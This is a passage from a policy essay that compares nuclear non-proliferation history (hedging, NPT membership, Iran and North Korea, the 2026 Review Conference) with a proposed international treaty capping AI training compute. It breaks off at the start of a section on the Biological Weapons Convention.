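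In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces during a revolt, and rebels killed him. Libya's 2003 disarmament deal had not promised to protect his government from its own people, but North Korea cited Libya that March as proof that disarmament invites attack, and has cited it again since. The United States later left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. That is a more direct warning about accepting limits in exchange for benefits, because Iran lost its benefit without breaking the deal.

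In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, as part of a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that has held since. It then bought four South Korean reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. The reactors are valuable, but they depend on foreign fuel and give the Emirates no way to enrich uranium. However, the Emirates had no enrichment programme to abandon and had already renounced enrichment in a 2008 policy paper. Because the agreement made an existing choice binding, it is poor evidence that an offer of reactors can persuade a government that wants the option of enrichment to give it up.

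Few other states have accepted the terms the Emirates did, which American officials called the "Gold Standard". Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes Taiwan, which depends on American protection, as the second to meet them. Saudi Arabia long resisted them, and Vietnam agreed only to a non-binding statement. The Emirates' agreement protects it by promising terms no worse than the United States gives any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. India had received its exemption only a year before that agreement, so a government comparing the two could see that a state with nuclear weapons had kept its enrichment plants and still got reactors.

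Other governments could reasonably conclude from these cases that they should not permanently give something up for a promise the other side can break. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty partly addresses that concern because members keep their chips and could resume training if the agreement collapsed. However, keeping the chips also makes cheating faster.

### When an access guarantee works

An *access guarantee* promises that states accepting limits on a technology will still get its peaceful benefits. Judging by the nuclear evidence, a guarantee works only if it meets four conditions. First, the benefit must be valuable to the state being offered it. Reactors were valuable to Japan, but the fuel bank has not yet been valuable to any state. Second, the benefit must be hard to get elsewhere. Third, the giver must be able to withdraw it after a violation, and must not withdraw it otherwise.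 Fourth, the benefit must not itself build up the forbidden capability. Imported reactor fuel meets this condition, but training in enrichment does not.

The benefits that an AI agreement could offer meet these conditions unevenly.

| Benefit | Hard to get elsewhere | Revocable | Builds the forbidden capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model weights | No, once someone has published them | No | Yes, as a base for further training |
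| Chips delivered to the state | For now | Only future deliveries and support | Yes |
| Computing power rented abroad | For now | Yes | Only if monitoring fails |
| Online access to a closed model | Only while open-weight models lag behind | Yes | Partly |
| Military protection | Yes, for most allies | Yes | No |

All the AI benefits are valuable and should become more so as economies come to depend on them. They are less certain to stay scarce, because open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones. If an agreement froze the frontier but let companies keep publishing weights, the open models would eventually catch up and online access would be worth almost nothing as a reward. The draft treaty also lets states that refuse to join rent computing power from members, which repeats an early mistake of the nuclear suppliers.

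The last condition is the hardest to meet. A power reactor's fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb, so a state without an enrichment or reprocessing plant cannot readily turn the benefit into a weapon. Chips lack this safeguard, because those that run a model can usually train one too, with only a change of software. By the draft's figures, a state that received 10,000 H100s to run models for its hospitals and ministries could reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Inspectors would have to notice the change within a day to stop the state from passing the ceiling.

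Online access is closer to imported fuel, because the supplier keeps the weights and can close the account. It still helps a customer somewhat in developing its own AI, since developers can train a new model on an existing one's answers, and a capable model can assist with AI research. The supplier could watch for both. The larger problem is that the recipient's hospitals and ministries would stop working properly if a foreign government cut off access. A government that remembers what happened to Ukraine and Iran will prefer to have the chips on its own territory because they are much harder to take away there, although this also makes them much easier to misuse.

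## The view that states will sign and keep the option open

A government that distrusts promised benefits can sign a limits agreement and keep the means to break it. Several members of the NPT have done this with nuclear technology. If states treated AI the same way, many could sign an agreement and remain close to having the capability it forbids.

### Why states stop short of a bomb

In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite (2003) described nuclear hedging as keeping, or appearing to keep, the option of building a bomb within several weeks to a few years, using the state's own technical capacity. Levite placed this strategy between pursuing a bomb and giving up the pursuit. He thought hedging helped explain why the dozens of nuclear powers that forecasters feared in the 1960s never appeared, but he gave most of the credit to the political climate that the United States created.

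The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes three types of nuclear hedging in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and a later book, *Seeking the Bomb*. A *technical hedger* faces no pressing threat. It builds up nuclear technology, mostly for civil reasons, and leaves the military use open. An *insurance hedger* faces a serious threat but has a great power's promise of protection, and it shortens its path to a bomb in case the protector leaves. A *hard hedger* faces a threat without such an ally, but its leaders do not agree on building a weapon. It puts many of the parts in place and waits, a position that the Arms Control Association's review of *Seeking the Bomb* describes as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never".

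Each type of hedger would build a bomb for a different reason. An insurance hedger might build one if its ally withdrew, and a hard hedger might if a new government settled the domestic debate in favor of building one. A technical hedger would not build one unless an enemy emerged.

### How many states had the option

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) measures latency by the plants that make plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because these are the hardest parts of a bomb to get. It examines the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and identifies 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants, dating from 1939 to 2012, in 31 countries. Ten of those 31 went on to build nuclear weapons. The number of countries operating such plants peaked at 22 in 1987.

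In the dataset, 22 of the 31 countries built plants at least partly for military purposes, and 21 built at least one in secret. Even if all ten nuclear-armed states are among the 22, another 12 took a military step toward the bomb and stopped. This is good evidence that governments can stay near a threshold without crossing it, though some of the 12 stopped under pressure.

The count of 31 is inclusive, because a single small plant is enough to qualify and 40% of the plants were laboratories. Sagan (2010) criticises looser claims, such as Greenpeace's 2005 statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months.

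### What the option is worth

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studies states that use nuclear latency to bargain, winning concessions by threatening to build a bomb. Such a state has to convince the other side that it will build the bomb if its demands are refused and will not build it if they are met. Greater capability makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. To illustrate, suppose a state has capability *x* on a scale from 0 to 1, its threat has credibility *x*, and its promise has credibility 1 − *x*. If its leverage is proportional to the product, *x*(1 − *x*), leverage is greatest at *x* = ½. Volpe finds that leverage actually peaks at about the point where a state becomes able to produce bomb material.

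Matthew Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, asks whether latency can also prevent an attack. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation. A latent state can also threaten to build a bomb and use it later in the war, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. Delay weakens all of these threats, because an attacker may destroy its nuclear facilities or win the war before the bomb is ready.

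Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to deter only under certain conditions. The state needs enrichment or reprocessing plants that its enemies know about, and the stakes must be high enough that they believe it would build a bomb despite the consequences. Deterrence by proliferation also requires the state to comply with treaties and avoid work that has no civil use, such as preparing a nuclear test site, because an enemy that expects it to build a bomb anyway has no reason to hold back. Even when a state meets all the conditions, Fuhrmann predicts only that deterrence may succeed.

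The statistical evidence is mixed. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latent states were nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute, other things being equal, but called the result preliminary. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), counted violent disputes and found no such protection. They also found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions, and concluded that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence".

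Both findings could be true if latency discourages minor confrontations but not serious attacks. Fuhrmann's later work suggests another explanation, that the average combines two different groups of states. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), he finds that states with restrained programmes tend to win more favourable policies from their adversaries, while those actively pursuing a weapon risk preventive strikes. He and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered such strikes.

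### Japan and Iran

Japan has come very close to a nuclear weapons capability without provoking anyone to stop it. It keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for one bomb. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could make at least a crude weapon within a year, while other estimates that Fuhrmann cites range from under six months to two years. Japan has belonged to the NPT since 1976, inspectors visit its plants, and the United States protects it.

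Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger and Fuhrmann also considers it a hedger, but Carlson (2022) cautions that building sensitive plants does not prove an intention to make weapons. The treaty works the same way whether or not Japan is hedging, as long as Japan trusts the American promise. If Japan stopped trusting that promise, its neighbours would quickly want to know whether it had been hedging.

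Iran's hedge brought it sanctions and then war. It halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 but kept improving its ability to enrich uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep the option of building a weapon, but in return for relief from sanctions it removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave up most of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's *breakout time*, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

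A critic at the Hoover Institution objects that the limits were temporary and reversible, and that Iran spent the proceeds on missiles and allied militias. The limits did prove reversible, but Iran reversed them after the United States had left the deal in 2018. By October 2023 it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, according to Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*

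Eric Brewer studied what Iran gained from that position after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. At first the option seemed to work. The United States twice persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared Iran would respond by expanding its programme. In spring 2024 Iranian officials threatened to build a bomb if Israel attacked certain targets. Israel struck Iranian territory that April and again, much harder, in October. By then the threats had largely stopped, and Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to see them as an invitation to attack. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

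Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions. American and Israeli intelligence agencies believed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb, although they saw his scientists closing the remaining technical gaps. Fuhrmann had argued that enemies are reluctant to strike a programme as advanced as Iran's because its plants are dispersed and buried and an attack could spread radioactive material, but Israel attacked anyway. Brewer thinks Israel trusted its intelligence to detect any rush to build a bomb in time, doubted Iran would try, and no longer feared retaliation because it had already weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah. He also stresses that President Donald Trump, unlike his predecessor, was willing to let Israel attack.

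The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, on a larger scale and aiming to topple the government. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, as Small Wars Journal recounts, but did not produce a settlement. The research group Defense Priorities argues that the war failed to end Iran's nuclear programme and gave the country lasting leverage through its control of the Strait of Hormuz, which tankers leaving the Persian Gulf must use. If so, the threat to shipping protected Iran better than the nuclear option it had spent two decades preparing.

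Despite the withdrawal bills in its parliament, Iran had not left the NPT by late November 2026. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that one senior deputy thought the attacks had made the treaty's relevance doubtful. In September another deputy, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, had said that senior officials had ruled out leaving. According to the Egyptian newspaper Vetogate, he argued that Iran should withdraw only once it had a weapon, because even debating withdrawal could bring further harm. That reasoning is sound for a state that is hedging, since membership gives it some protection when it is most vulnerable.

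In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Brewer is confident that no country will want to copy Iran. But Iran's experience may lead some governments to stay well back from the nuclear threshold and others to cross it as fast as possible. Japan's approach is more attractive than either, but it requires a powerful ally.

### From the threshold to the capability

A state could legally do much of its hedging under an AI agreement. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, it would already have its registered chips and its engineers on permitted work. It could also build data centres with more power than they currently needed and store good training data. Methods that made training cheaper would help even more. The draft forbids research on them, but a small team doing it would leave few traces, so inspectors would find it much harder to detect this research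 than to count chips.

The table compares how long different states would take to get from what they have to what a treaty forbids. The AI figures use the same chip performance as the draft treaty.

| Starting point | Remaining step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No enrichment or reprocessing plant | Produce significant amounts of bomb material | 10 years on average |
| Japan in 1999 | Build a crude bomb | Within a year |
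| Iran in October 2023 | Enrich uranium for one bomb | Weeks |
| 10,000 linked H100s | Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | About 4 months |
| 100,000 linked H100s | Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | About 12 days |

Fuhrmann's ten-year average, from a 2005 technical study, is much longer than Kemp's two years for centrifuges because Kemp counted only the time to a working machine. By the study's stricter standard, only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuge enrichment succeeded. They took an average of ten years to open a demonstration plant and 15 to open a large one. Reaching the nuclear threshold is therefore slow even when the basic machine is not hard to design.

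The AI times are minimums for a state that has prepared thoroughly. A developer also needs trial runs and further training after the main run, and engineers who had trained only small models for years would probably make expensive mistakes. A hedger would spend much of its effort removing these delays in advance. If it had also kept secret a method six times as efficient as the public ones, its 10,000 chips would need less than three weeks instead of four months.

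Iran would still have had to turn its uranium into a working weapon, which could have taken months, but a state that finished training a model could start using it the same day on the same chips.

A treaty could try to lengthen AI breakout times, as the 2015 nuclear deal did for Iran. To keep the time needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations at three months, members would have to limit each country to about 13,000 H100s or the equivalent. Countries with large data centres already have far more, so they would have to destroy most of their chips, move them abroad or fit them with devices that prevent large training runs. Otherwise the agreement would depend on members responding to a violation within days, and Iran's adversaries argued for two decades about how to respond to its nuclear programme.

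AI latency would also be harder to bargain with than nuclear latency is in Volpe's theory. Any country with 100,000 chips could credibly threaten to train a forbidden model, but it would struggle to convince others that it would not. A nuclear hedger can reassure others by avoiding work that has no civil use, but very little of the work in a data centre is of that kind. A government could show some restraint by spreading its chips across small sites with slow connections, which suit running models better than training them.

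Such a government would also have more to fear from a preventive strike. Large data centres are easy to spot and damage, and bombing one spreads no radioactive material. The draft treaty permits such an attack as a last resort. The owner could protect trained models by copying them elsewhere, but could not protect the chips this way.

### Europe's data centres and other national programmes

Governments are already building, for other reasons, what a state would need if it signed limits but wanted to keep the option open. At a summit in Dublin in November 2026, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe plans seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) adds that she put the cost of the wider goal, technological sovereignty,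 at €500 billion or more. According to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026), the EU's envoy for industrial AI wants the continent to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 and to concentrate on fields such as health, manufacturing and robotics.

When the Commission proposed these centres in 2025, it expected each to hold about 100,000 advanced chips. A centre that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days with H100 chips, and sooner with newer ones. South Korea's government pays domestic companies to develop their own large models, and Nvidia announced in October 2025 that the country would receive more than 260,000 of its chips. India buys computing power and rents it cheaply to local developers.

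None of these programmes is strictly a hedge, because no agreement yet forbids what they might produce. Europe's looks mostly like industrial policy. It is public and aims at ordinary industries, and its €30 billion is less than Anthropic alone would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its recent rate. But the Commission also wants the gigafactories to train very large models, which would not be necessary if companies only wanted to use AI in factories and hospitals.

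The plan is somewhat like Narang's insurance hedging, since Europe is preparing in case a friendly power stops supplying it. According to RSIS (2026), Russia has more than 40% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, and its invasion of Ukraine has likewise led other countries to consider enriching their own uranium to protect against supply shocks. They want secure fuel, but the plants would also give them nuclear latency. Similarly, a gigafactory built for European companies would become part of a breakout capability once the EU's members signed a cap, whatever its builders intended. It would not make those members independent, though, as long as its chips came from American designers.

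Once an agreement existed, a government's behaviour would be better evidence of its intentions than the size of its data centres. A government interested only in industry would fill them with paying work and buy foreign models whenever those were cheaper. A government keeping its option open would hold capacity in reserve, insist on linking its chips into large clusters, and keep a team able to train a frontier model even if it had no commercial use for such a model. Many governments would do some of each, and officials in the same government might disagree about the purpose.

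### Whether an agreement can tolerate hedging

Few states would join an agreement that gave up the option of resuming AI development. Nearly every state joined the NPT, which rules out only nuclear weapons, but few accepted the American terms that ruled out uranium enrichment. Likewise, a government that doubts the other members' promises would more readily sign a cap on AI if it could resume training later.

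Each member's option can make the others nervous. Jeffrey Kaplow analysed nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the non-proliferation regime were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations recently. Legal hedging is not a violation, but a member that cannot tell the two apart may react as if it were. Fuhrmann recounts that Thomas Schelling and other strategists also worried that if several states could rearm quickly, each might rush to do so first and then attack its rivals before they caught up.

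How dangerous such a race would be depends on the lead it gave the winner. Suppose two members each need 12 days to train a forbidden model, and each would notice within two days if the other started. If one cheats and the other starts training as soon as it notices, the cheat finishes at most two days ahead. If a two-day lead is worth little, neither has much reason to cheat, and the agreement may be more stable because both could match a violation. A member without a large cluster could not do this and would have to rely on one that could.

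Matching fails if the first capable system gives its owner a permanent advantage within those two days. It also fails if the main danger is losing control of the system, because the second member would respond to one dangerous training run by starting another. Hedging therefore fits better with an agreement that prevents any country from getting too far ahead than with one that aims to ensure nobody builds superintelligence, like the draft by Scher and colleagues.

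## Who joined the nuclear treaty, and whether it changed what they did

Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and only North Korea has left it. If the treaty caused its members' restraint, an agreement on AI might also restrain the states that join. But if it mainly attracted governments that did not want the bomb, its wide membership is weak evidence about how a state that wants the capability would behave. The order in which states joined gives some indication of which explanation is right.

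### Four decades of accessions

| Period | New members | Notable cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–70 | 64 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, Mexico, Sweden, Iraq, Iran |
| 1971–79 | 46 | Australia (1973), West Germany, Italy and South Korea (1975), Japan (1976), Switzerland (1977) |
| 1980–89 | 29 | Turkey (1980), Egypt (1981), North Korea (1985), Spain (1987), Saudi Arabia (1988) |
| 1990–99 | 51 | South Africa (1991), France and China (1992), Ukraine (1994), Argentina (1995), Brazil (1998) |
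| Since 2000 | 4 | Cuba (2002), Timor-Leste (2003), Montenegro (2006), Palestine (2015) |

The table counts successor states as new members and leaves out Taiwan, which ratified in 1970. Its total is 194 because it includes Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Yugoslavia, which no longer exist. Without them the total is 191, the same as the UN's count, which still includes North Korea.

Many of the earliest members, such as Botswana, Mali and Nepal, had no nuclear industry. Several industrial states signed by early 1970 but took years to ratify. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified on 2 May 1975, just before the treaty's first review conference. Switzerland took more than seven years.

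Most of the important latecomers gave up little by joining. France and China could keep their arsenals, which the treaty recognises. South Africa had already dismantled its weapons, and Argentina and Brazil had ended their weapons efforts and accepted full safeguards. Ukraine is the main exception, since it still had Soviet warheads on its territory.

India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed the treaty. None had tested a bomb by its cut-off date of 1 January 1967, so they could join only by disarming, as South Africa did. The fourth state outside the treaty is South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

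### What predicted an early signature

*Leaders and Laggards*, a working paper by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, uses data from 1968 to 2000 to test whether economic, security and political conditions changed how likely states were to join the treaty. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, calls it arguably the most carefully crafted statistical analysis of when and why states join. Its event-history models estimate the chance that a state still outside the treaty will join in a given year. To illustrate, if that chance were 20%, half of such states would join within about three years, but at 4% it would take about 17 years.

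States that were in safe regions, or that would have found a bomb too difficult or expensive to build, joined the nuclear treaty relatively quickly. States with more to lose by giving up the option of building a bomb joined later. Canada and Sweden could both have built one but joined early. Canada shared most of the dangers it faced with its American ally, and Sweden had already decided against a bomb.

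This result is discouraging for a late AI agreement. Some states joined the NPT partly because they could not build a bomb and so lost nothing by promising not to. As training a frontier model gets cheaper, fewer states will be in that position. A government that would sign a cap today, while it has no hope of reaching the limit, may hesitate in 2030.

Difficulty and safety do not explain why so many states joined in the 1990s. *Leaders and Laggards* treats joining as each state's own calculation, but Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, argues that states are also reluctant to give up the bomb unless they expect others to comply. They therefore join when the treaty looks effective, with many members, strong inspections and firm enforcement. Kaplow thinks this explains changes in joining over time better than American pressure does. *A subtle call to greatness* emphasizes the role of the United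 States, arguing that holdouts could escape pressure during the Cold War by playing the superpowers against each other, but could no longer do so after the Soviet collapse.

Both explanations have less to account for than the total of 51 new members suggests. Of these, 21 came from the break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. The other 30 are about as many as joined in the 1980s, although these 30 were more important countries.

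If Kaplow is right, the drafters of an AI agreement don't have to weaken its inspections to attract members, because strict inspections reassure states that fear being cheated. That would apply to governments that want the limit to work, but a government that wants to keep the option of exceeding it would see the same inspections as a drawback.

### How a useless treaty can look effective

Members of the NPT have sought nuclear weapons less often than non-members. The treaty may explain only part of this difference, because the states that joined might have shown some of that restraint anyway (a *selection effect*).

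In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 80 have no real interest in the bomb, and each of them has a 1% chance of starting a weapons programme in the next decade. The other 20 are interested, and each has a 30% chance. Seventy-six of the uninterested states and four of the interested ones join a treaty, which has no influence on any of them.

| | Uninterested | Interested | Expected programmes | Rate |
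|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 76 | 4 | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| Outsiders | 4 | 16 | 4.84 | 24.2% |

In this example, members are a tenth as likely as outsiders to start a programme, even though the treaty has no effect. If the treaty instead halved the chance for its four interested members, from 30% to 15%, the members' overall rate would fall only from 2.5% to 1.7%. A comparison of all members with all outsiders would therefore show a similar gap in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to compare interested members with interested outsiders, which is difficult because governments hide their interest.

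The best-known dispute over this problem is about a monetary agreement. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, in which governments promise not to restrict ordinary foreign payments. She found that the unmeasured traits that led states to accept the article also made them much more likely to follow it, so earlier work had considerably overstated its effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that selection is a problem but dispute both her statistical method and her conclusion. They argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint.

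### Estimates for the NPT

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Using data for 1970 to 2000, they estimated how willing each state already was to take on treaty commitments, then used this and other traits to calculate its probability of ratifying the NPT. They matched members with non-members that had similar probabilities. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

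The ratio is more useful than the percentages, because 6.65% cannot be the chance that a typical outsider would start a weapons programme. Miller's data, which cover an overlapping period, contain 15 new programmes in about 6,200 country-years, a rate of 0.24%. The 6.65% figure is more than 25 times as high. It may reflect states unusually interested in nuclear weapons, or count every year in which a programme was running.

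According to the essay, the study is the most credible statistical answer so far, but statistics probably cannot settle the matter. It describes three types of member. The first never wanted the bomb. The second wanted it but joined under pressure, and was then held back by inspections and the threat of punishment. In the third, one government joined and a later one regretted it, but leaving would have revealed its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, and both have reason to pose as the first. Because governments did not join at random and history cannot be rerun without the treaty, its effect may be what economists call a fundamentally unidentified question.

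Fuhrmann and Lupu's correction depends on how well they measured willingness, and a government's attitude to treaties may not match its interest in a bomb. They calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, which is reassuring about the direction of the treaty's effect but much less so about its size. Their estimate is too high if outsiders stayed out because they wanted weapons, and too low if some governments joined as cover for cheating and so raised the members' rate of seeking weapons.

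Earlier studies do not settle whether the treaty reduced proliferation. Fuhrmann and Lupu tallied 13 statistical studies, of which six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The tally is less informative than 13 independent studies would be, because the studies reuse the same few weapons programmes, and reclassifying a handful of those programmes can change a result.

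Potter describes Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's finding that members were only slightly less likely to seek the bomb, and that the nuclear technology the treaty helps to spread cancelled out this benefit. Potter also describes Philipp Bleek's finding that signing had no effect on whether states started a weapons programme, but that members were less likely to finish one.

A simple count is consistent with Bleek's findings. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow identifies 16 states, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers, that have had a weapons programme since 1968. Nine of them belonged to the NPT at some point during their programme. Only one of those nine, North Korea, got the bomb, compared with four of the other seven (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa). This comparison also has a selection problem, because several of the members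 were badly run dictatorships of the kind Hymans expects to fail.

Historians of individual countries mostly treat the treaty as a secondary reason for nuclear restraint. Solingen found that most of the nine states in her study chose to stay non-nuclear before they ratified. South Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern less well because both continued weapons work after ratifying, but they stopped under American pressure, so their histories are little evidence that the treaty worked. Hymans adds that if the treaty had been the main restraint, many more states should have built bombs before it existed.

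Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt give more weight to norms. They found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities began to fall after 1960, and they emphasize a 1961 UN resolution, proposed by Ireland, that called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that became independent later tended to see being non-nuclear as normal for a good member of the world community. If they are right, some of the treaty's influence could have come before anyone signed it, and comparing members with non-members would miss that influence.

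The treaty probably restrained some of its members. There is better evidence that it stopped programmes from finishing than that it stopped them from starting. A sixfold reduction seems too large to rely on.

### Iraq and North Korea

The nine members with weapons programmes were Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Six of them had joined by the end of 1970, so joining early did not show good faith, though some of them decided they wanted a bomb only later. Syria, for example, ratified in 1969 and began building its secret reactor in 2001.

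Iraq also joined in 1969 and built up its programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, some of them next to the secret work. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* recounts the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, and experts have since concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The treaty had barely slowed the programme, which ended because of the war over Kuwait.

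The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which has 133 members according to the essay. Even so, inspectors largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

In North Korea's case, the inspections worked better than the response to them. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after the IAEA had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, North Korea gave notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its nuclear programme, but the deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

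North Korea tested a nuclear weapon thirteen years after it first gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The treaty provided the warning and much of the time to respond, but it had no means of enforcement, and the states that had those means could not agree on a lasting response. The essay concludes that the treaty made proliferation more difficult and easier to stop. Although nobody stopped North Korea, that conclusion seems fair in its case.

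### Whether one violation leads to another

A treaty's effect may also depend on how other members behave. In 1962 the UN's secretary-general asked governments under what conditions they would renounce nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did too. Kaplow builds on this idea, arguing that a state keeps its promise as long as it expects a large enough share of the other members to keep theirs. The share it needs is low if it is safe or unable to build a bomb, but high if it is capable and facing danger, in which case it may defect after a few violations elsewhere.

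Kaplow tests the theory on NPT members other than the five nuclear powers between 1968 and 2010. Kaplow measures the treaty's track record by the three-year change in the number of members seeking weapons. Each increase of one in this measure roughly doubled the odds that a member had a weapons programme. Programmes were also rarer when more members had accepted real inspections, and the track record mattered only when at least about a quarter of members had accepted them. Without inspections, there may be no known violations only because nobody checked.

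Contagion is plausible, but this test probably exaggerates it. A member that starts a programme adds to the count of violators, so unless the count omits that member, the link between the count and new programmes is partly automatic. Shared shocks could also have pushed several states toward the bomb at once, as India's test and American troop withdrawals may have done in the 1970s. Finally, the dates of the programmes come from later research, and other governments can hardly have reacted to an Iraqi programme at the time unless their intelligence services had detected it.

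Inspections also covered fewer members than the treaty required. Members must bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of joining, but only 55% had done so by 1995 and 87% by 2010.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, did not submit the eight-page final document for approval because he could see that the members would not agree. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded sites.

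Viet called a third failed review conference in a row "disastrous for this regime". The 2015 conference failed after the United States rejected a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed after Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear power station it occupies. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences cannot ignore regional disputes but should not focus on them.

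The lack of a document is weak evidence that the treaty is failing. Members also quarrelled at the first conference, in 1975, and the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal wrote afterwards that the whole plan was in disarray. More than 80 states have joined since then. No member left after the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed, and at the 2026 meeting governments still declared general support for the treaty.

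The attacks on Iran will matter more than an unsigned document to a government deciding whether to stay in the treaty. It will care whether Iran rebuilds its programme and whether accepting inspections protects a member from attack. Israel's 1981 strike on a safeguarded Iraqi reactor raised the same worry, and no state left the treaty over it. But the United States, one of the treaty's main sponsors, took part in the 2026 attacks, which it had not done in 1981.

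### What a long list of members would mean for AI

An AI agreement could have 170 members and restrain almost none of them. Suppose 15 states could train a frontier model, and only one of them signed, along with 169 states without that ability. The agreement would cover nearly nine-tenths of the world's states but only one of the 15 capable ones. The share of capable states that had joined, or the share of the world's compute under inspection, would measure success better than the number of signatures.

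Even if treaties mostly enrol states already willing to accept limits, an agreement can help enforcement by showing which capable states refuse to join. This works only if membership is demanding from the start. Iraq could join the nuclear treaty in 1969 because making a promise was easy and inspectors checked only what it declared. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require members to register their chips within 120 days. States would find it harder to use such a treaty as cover for breaking the limits, so it would probably have fewer members.

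If treaties also restrain states that don't want to comply, they do so largely by exposing violations while others can still act. North Korea took more than three years to test a bomb after leaving the nuclear treaty. A state with 100,000 registered chips could leave an AI agreement and train a model using 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The agreement would therefore do less to restrain a new government that regrets its predecessor's signature, because that government could finish training before other states had organised a response.

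Reassurance also depends on inspections. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. A few years without a detected violation would be good evidence of compliance while a forbidden training run needs thousands of chips. Once a run needs only a few dozen, the same record could equally mean that inspectors had missed violations, and the most capable members would have the most reason to suspect this.

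## What happened to treaties on weapons that are cheap to make

Even a state with good centrifuge engineers needs years to produce material for a nuclear bomb, but a country that makes pesticides or vaccines already has most of the equipment and trained people needed to make nerve gas or anthrax. Low technical barriers alone do not seem to ruin arms treaties, however. The bans on chemical and biological weapons each have about as many members as the NPT, although the two bans have worked very differently.

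### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins as weapons, and to destroy any they have. The treaty has 189 members but no independent body to inspect them, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

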